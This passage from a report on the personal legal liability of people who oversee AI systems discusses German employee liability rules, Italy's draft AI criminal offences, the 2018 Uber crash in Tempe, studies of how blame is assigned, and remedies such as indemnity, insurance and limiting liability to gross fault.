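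In a 2010 case, a cleaner at a German radiology practice tried to silence an alarm on an MRI scanner and mistakenly pressed a stop button that shut down its magnet. The repairs cost more than €30,000. The Federal Labour Court accepted that she had been grossly negligent, but she had to pay only €3,840, a year of her wages. An overseer who stopped the bank's system by mistake might be treated similarly, and the mistake would probably look less careless than the cleaner's.

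The scale applies between employer and employee and does not bind an injured third party. If a third party sues an employee, she can demand that her employer cover the part she should not have to bear under the scale, but that right is worth little if the employer is bankrupt.

Doctors are more exposed to liability, since their mistakes injure people and tort law protects health. A patient can often sue both the hospital and the doctor, though the hospital's insurance usually covers its employed doctors. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain that German courts often rely on a court-appointed expert to judge whether the doctor did what a competent colleague would have done in the circumstances. A doctor therefore cannot defend herself just by showing that she followed the AI. Unlike the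 credit officer, she may also have to answer to the body that licenses her.

### Criminal law and Italy's test of control

Wrongly refusing a loan is not normally a crime, unless the officer deliberately discriminated in a country where that is a crime. Negligently killing or injuring someone is a crime in much of Europe, so overseers of medical systems and vehicles are at greater risk of prosecution, and their employers cannot serve a prison sentence for them.

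Italy is preparing offences that specifically target a lack of oversight. Article 24(5) of its Law 132/2025 instructed the government to specify when individuals are criminally liable for offences involving AI, taking into account how much control they actually had over the system. The legal scholar Picotti criticised parliament for delegating the creation of new offences without clear guiding criteria.

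The Italian government gave preliminary approval to two draft decrees on 10 June 2026 (Ferrari, 2026). One, *Atto del Governo n. 418* (Senato della Repubblica, 2026), covers criminal and civil liability. Its proposed Article 437-bis of the Criminal Code would apply to anyone involved in designing, training, producing, marketing or professionally using a high-risk system who fails to adopt suitable technical safety measures or human oversight measures. If the failure put people's lives or physical safety in concrete danger, the penalty would be three to ten years in prison, even if nobody was hurt. In September, Rinaldini (2026) wrote that AI offences were about to be added to those for which Italian companies themselves can be liable, and distinguished intentional from negligent failures to adopt oversight measures.

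"Professional use" could include a doctor who reads scans with an AI system. But she does not usually decide whether the hospital has a second reader or how many scans she must read in an hour. Under a test of actual control, responsibility would fall on the manager who makes those decisions, and on the doctor only for what she could have done herself. Italian overseers should check whether the final decree applies that test to this offence, because without the test the offence covers a very broad range of people.

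### The crash in Tempe

The best-known prosecution of someone who oversaw an automated system followed a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, who was later prosecuted, was overseeing the car from the driver's seat.

The operator's job was to monitor the road and the driving system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. She had completed the same test route 73 times with the car driving itself. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision.

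| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 seconds | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could now see her ahead |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determines that a crash is imminent, and holds back its braking for one second |
| About 1 second | Vasquez looks up |
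| 0.2 seconds | The delay ends, but the system does not brake hard because it can no longer prevent the crash |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez starts to steer away |

The system kept reclassifying Herzberg, each time without using her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. In a later reconstruction with a dummy, an ordinary Volvo of the same model either stopped in time or hit the dummy at a much lower speed.

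Vasquez streamed a television show throughout the trip and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She told investigators that she had been using the company's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Investigators also found that Uber had made inattention more likely and more dangerous. In the autumn of 2017, it had removed the second person from each car to run more cars. Its testing division had no safety department and no manager whose only job was safety. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings. The recordings they did watch, over about ten months, showed 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever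 checked Vasquez's recordings, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign legal blame, and US law bars its reports as evidence in claims for damages.

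Prosecutors in a neighbouring county announced in March 2019 that they saw no basis for charging Uber. The company had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors did charge Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). If she completed it, a court could reduce her conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour.

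### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the human closest to an automated system takes the blame when the whole system fails, despite having only limited control over it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. After both, public attention focused on the mistakes of the operators and pilots.

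The outcome in Tempe fits Elish's idea well, since the only person convicted was the one with the least power over how Uber ran its tests. The facts fit it less well, because Vasquez could have prevented the crash by doing her job. It is hard to call her a scapegoat when she was watching television while the car was traveling at 45 miles an hour. The better criticism of the criminal case is that it dealt with only one of the causes.

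The system-safety paper *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It argues that accidents come from a combination of factors and often have no single root cause such as operator error. It recommends assuming that the people who run a system generally act in good faith on the information they have. Vasquez's conduct makes that assumption harder to accept, but Uber already knew that some operators used their phones, and an employer that expects a failure can design safeguards against it. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

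A credit officer who has 101 seconds for each application would be a clearer example of a moral crumple zone. The bank's records would show that she clicked "confirm", but not who decided that two officers were enough.

### Who people blame

Several experiments have measured blame directly, and their results seem to conflict.

People feel less responsible when they have no real choice. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations. An AI system blocked actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one of the six possible actions, depending on their group. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one action felt less responsible for the crash than those in the other groups did. Those with two actions felt about as responsible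 as those with six.

Participants could also reject every action, but did so in only 44 of 2,800 decisions, probably because this could not save the drone. The group with one action made the best decisions in the first nine situations, when the AI's advice was always right, but this design also made people feel least responsible. The bank's officers may also feel less responsible if they can only click "confirm" or leave the file unfinished.

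Working with an AI can also increase the responsibility that people assign to the human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, but were not told which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, they gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when her teammate was an AI than when it was another person. This was true even when participants imagined themselves as the human. Participants seemed to see the AI as less free to choose its actions.

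Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 300 adults about a legal decision that turned out to be wrong. Participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7 when the AI only organised documents, 4.44 when it made a recommendation she could revise, and 3.87 when it did most of the analysis and she checked for obvious procedural errors.

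The two results are compatible because the comparisons differ. A credit officer may get more blame when working with an AI than with a colleague, but less blame as the AI does more. Liu and Li also changed the AI's tasks, the reviewer's authority and the reviewer's chances to intervene together, so their study cannot show which of these mattered. The reviewer in the last scenario had very little influence but still received more than half of the maximum score.

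Nobody can sue an AI, so any blame placed on it has to shift to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm. About 36% gave the AI part of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, the share given to the victim or the person using the AI became noticeably larger. A proportional increase in everyone's share could explain this, but in 26 judgements the victim's or user's share grew by more than that. The users were not trained overseers, but they were the people closest to the AI.

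### Disagreeing with the AI can look worse

People are more likely to blame a doctor for a mistake if the AI got the case right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it.

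According to AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, 72.9% of people held the radiologist liable after she contradicted the AI, but 48.8% did when told that half of the AI's alarms were false. The bank's test results could help a credit officer in the same way by showing how often its AI is wrong, so she has a reason to want them kept.

The order of work may also affect blame. In a 2026 study with nearly 300 mock jurors, described by Penn State, perceived liability depended on how the hospital had built the AI into the radiologist's routine.

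German courts do not use juries in malpractice cases, so Tacconelli and colleagues surveyed 248 German physicians as well as 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. Everyone read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, the physicians rated accepting it as more reasonable than rejecting it (6.03 against 5.31 out of 7), and both groups of laypeople agreed. When it recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting got similar ratings.

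This experiment suggests that following an AI is safest when its advice is conventional. It does not prove that disagreeing with an AI is risky in itself, because a doctor who rejects standard advice also departs from standard care. It also measured only how reasonable a decision looked, and a court would have to consider more evidence than a short written case.

Felt responsibility, public blame and legal liability depend on different things. An officer who could only click "confirm" may feel innocent because she had no choice, while a journalist may blame her because her name is on the refusal. A court would ask whether she had a duty to the applicant, whether a reasonable person in her position would have acted differently, and whether the law lets the applicant sue her. The bank should not assume that an officer who feels responsible is legally liable, or that a liable officer will feel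 responsible enough to be careful.

### Does personal liability make overseers more careful?

There is a reasonable case for holding overseers personally liable. An overseer who might have to repay part of a loss has a reason to stay attentive, whereas a fine on the company may seem too remote to influence how one employee works. It would also be unfair to excuse someone who knowingly ignored people whose safety depended on her.

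But the evidence that the threat of liability improves attention is weak. In the dashboard experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, the notice about legal responsibility made no significant difference. Participants had nothing at stake, so a real threat might work better. Vasquez could have lost her job for using a phone and been prosecuted for a crash, but she watched her show anyway. A threat deters less when nobody checks, and Uber hardly ever did. Liability can also only discourage choices, and someone who has been confirming refusals for six hours does not choose to overlook the next mistake.

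If people judge a doctor more harshly for missing something the AI flagged, she has a reason to accept every alarm. If the AI flags 100 scans and half of the alarms are false, a doctor who accepts them all sends 50 patients for tests they don't need and adds nothing to what the AI could have done alone.

**Defensive overrides.** Which decisions an overseer overrides to protect herself depends on which mistakes can lead to a claim. If the credit officer were liable only for wrong refusals, she could protect herself by overturning every doubtful refusal, and some of the borrowers she approved would be unable to repay. If she were liable only for bad loans, she would refuse more people.

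Few people would accept the job of overseer if they were personally liable for every error they missed. In the earlier example, eight officers corrected 60% of the wrong refusals but still missed 200 a month, or 25 each. If one in 20 of these 200 applicants recovered €2,900 from the officer personally, each officer would owe an average of €3,625 a month. Liability for negligence alone would cost officers much less, because most of the errors they missed would not be negligent.

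Doctors do accept this kind of risk, though uneasily, and usually with insurance and a high salary. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In a European survey, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcomes, and another 41% wanted them to share it with the manufacturer. These figures don't measure how many people would turn down an oversight role, so that part of the objection remains a plausible guess.

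On balance, personal liability makes sense for deliberate neglect but has little value for ordinary mistakes. The bank can deal with most inattention by planting errors, limiting shifts and checking the records, without putting an officer's savings at risk.

### Four ways to limit the risk

| Remedy | What it would do for the credit officer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only for gross fault | Excuse ordinary mistakes but not watching a film | Courts judge what was "gross" after the harm is known |
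| Indemnity from the bank | Pay claims and legal costs | Worthless if the bank is bankrupt, and no help against a prison sentence |
| Insurance | Pay even if the bank cannot | Policies usually exclude intentional harm and have limits |
| Liability only with real authority and time | Excuse errors she had no fair chance to catch | The bank may create the authority only on paper |

Germany already applies the first remedy to public officials. If an official who oversees a welfare system negligently breaches a duty towards a claimant, the state is normally liable instead, and it can recover the money from the official only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence. A legislature could extend this rule to everyone a deployer assigns to oversight under Article 26(2), and apply it to claims by third parties as well as by employers. Judges would still have to avoid treating a mistake as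 grossly negligent merely because it caused serious harm.

An indemnity is quicker because the bank can add it to the officer's contract right away. It should cover her legal fees from the first letter onwards, since almost three years passed between the charge against Vasquez and her plea. The bank could still refuse to pay if she caused harm intentionally, but a court, not the bank, should decide whether she was grossly negligent. Otherwise, she could lose the protection just when she and the bank start blaming each other.

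Insurance protects overseers if the bank fails, as the vehicle keeper's policy protects Germany's Technical Supervisor. The bank should check that its policy names overseers, because policies for directors and managers may not include a credit officer. It should also read its contract with the software company. Law professor Brian Sheppard told AJMC (2026) that he expects companies that develop AI tools to be in a better position to protect themselves from liability. If the software company does so, the bank and its staff will bear more of the risk.

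The fourth remedy addresses the moral crumple zone most directly. Before holding an overseer liable, a court would ask whether she could have changed the outcome, had enough information to see that something was wrong, and had enough time to act. The deployer should have to prove all three, since it designed the job and has the records. The credit officer with 101 seconds would not be liable for missing an error that takes six minutes to find. Vasquez might still have been liable, because she had a brake, a clear view and at least two seconds to act. The rule would not have protected her from the consequences of watching television, but the same trial would also have considered Uber's decision to leave her alone in the car.

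Because a bank can write "full authority" into any job description, the court should also look at whether managers reversed the officers' overrides.

The bank could reasonably combine an indemnity with insurance now, while lawmakers decide whether to limit liability to gross fault and to people with real control. Criminal law should stay available for deliberate neglect, including by managers who knew that nobody could do the job properly. The small savings banks that share a freelance statistician each need to agree in her contract to cap her liability. Germany's limits protect employees but generally not the self-employed, so without a cap she could owe all ten banks the full cost of an ordinary mistake.
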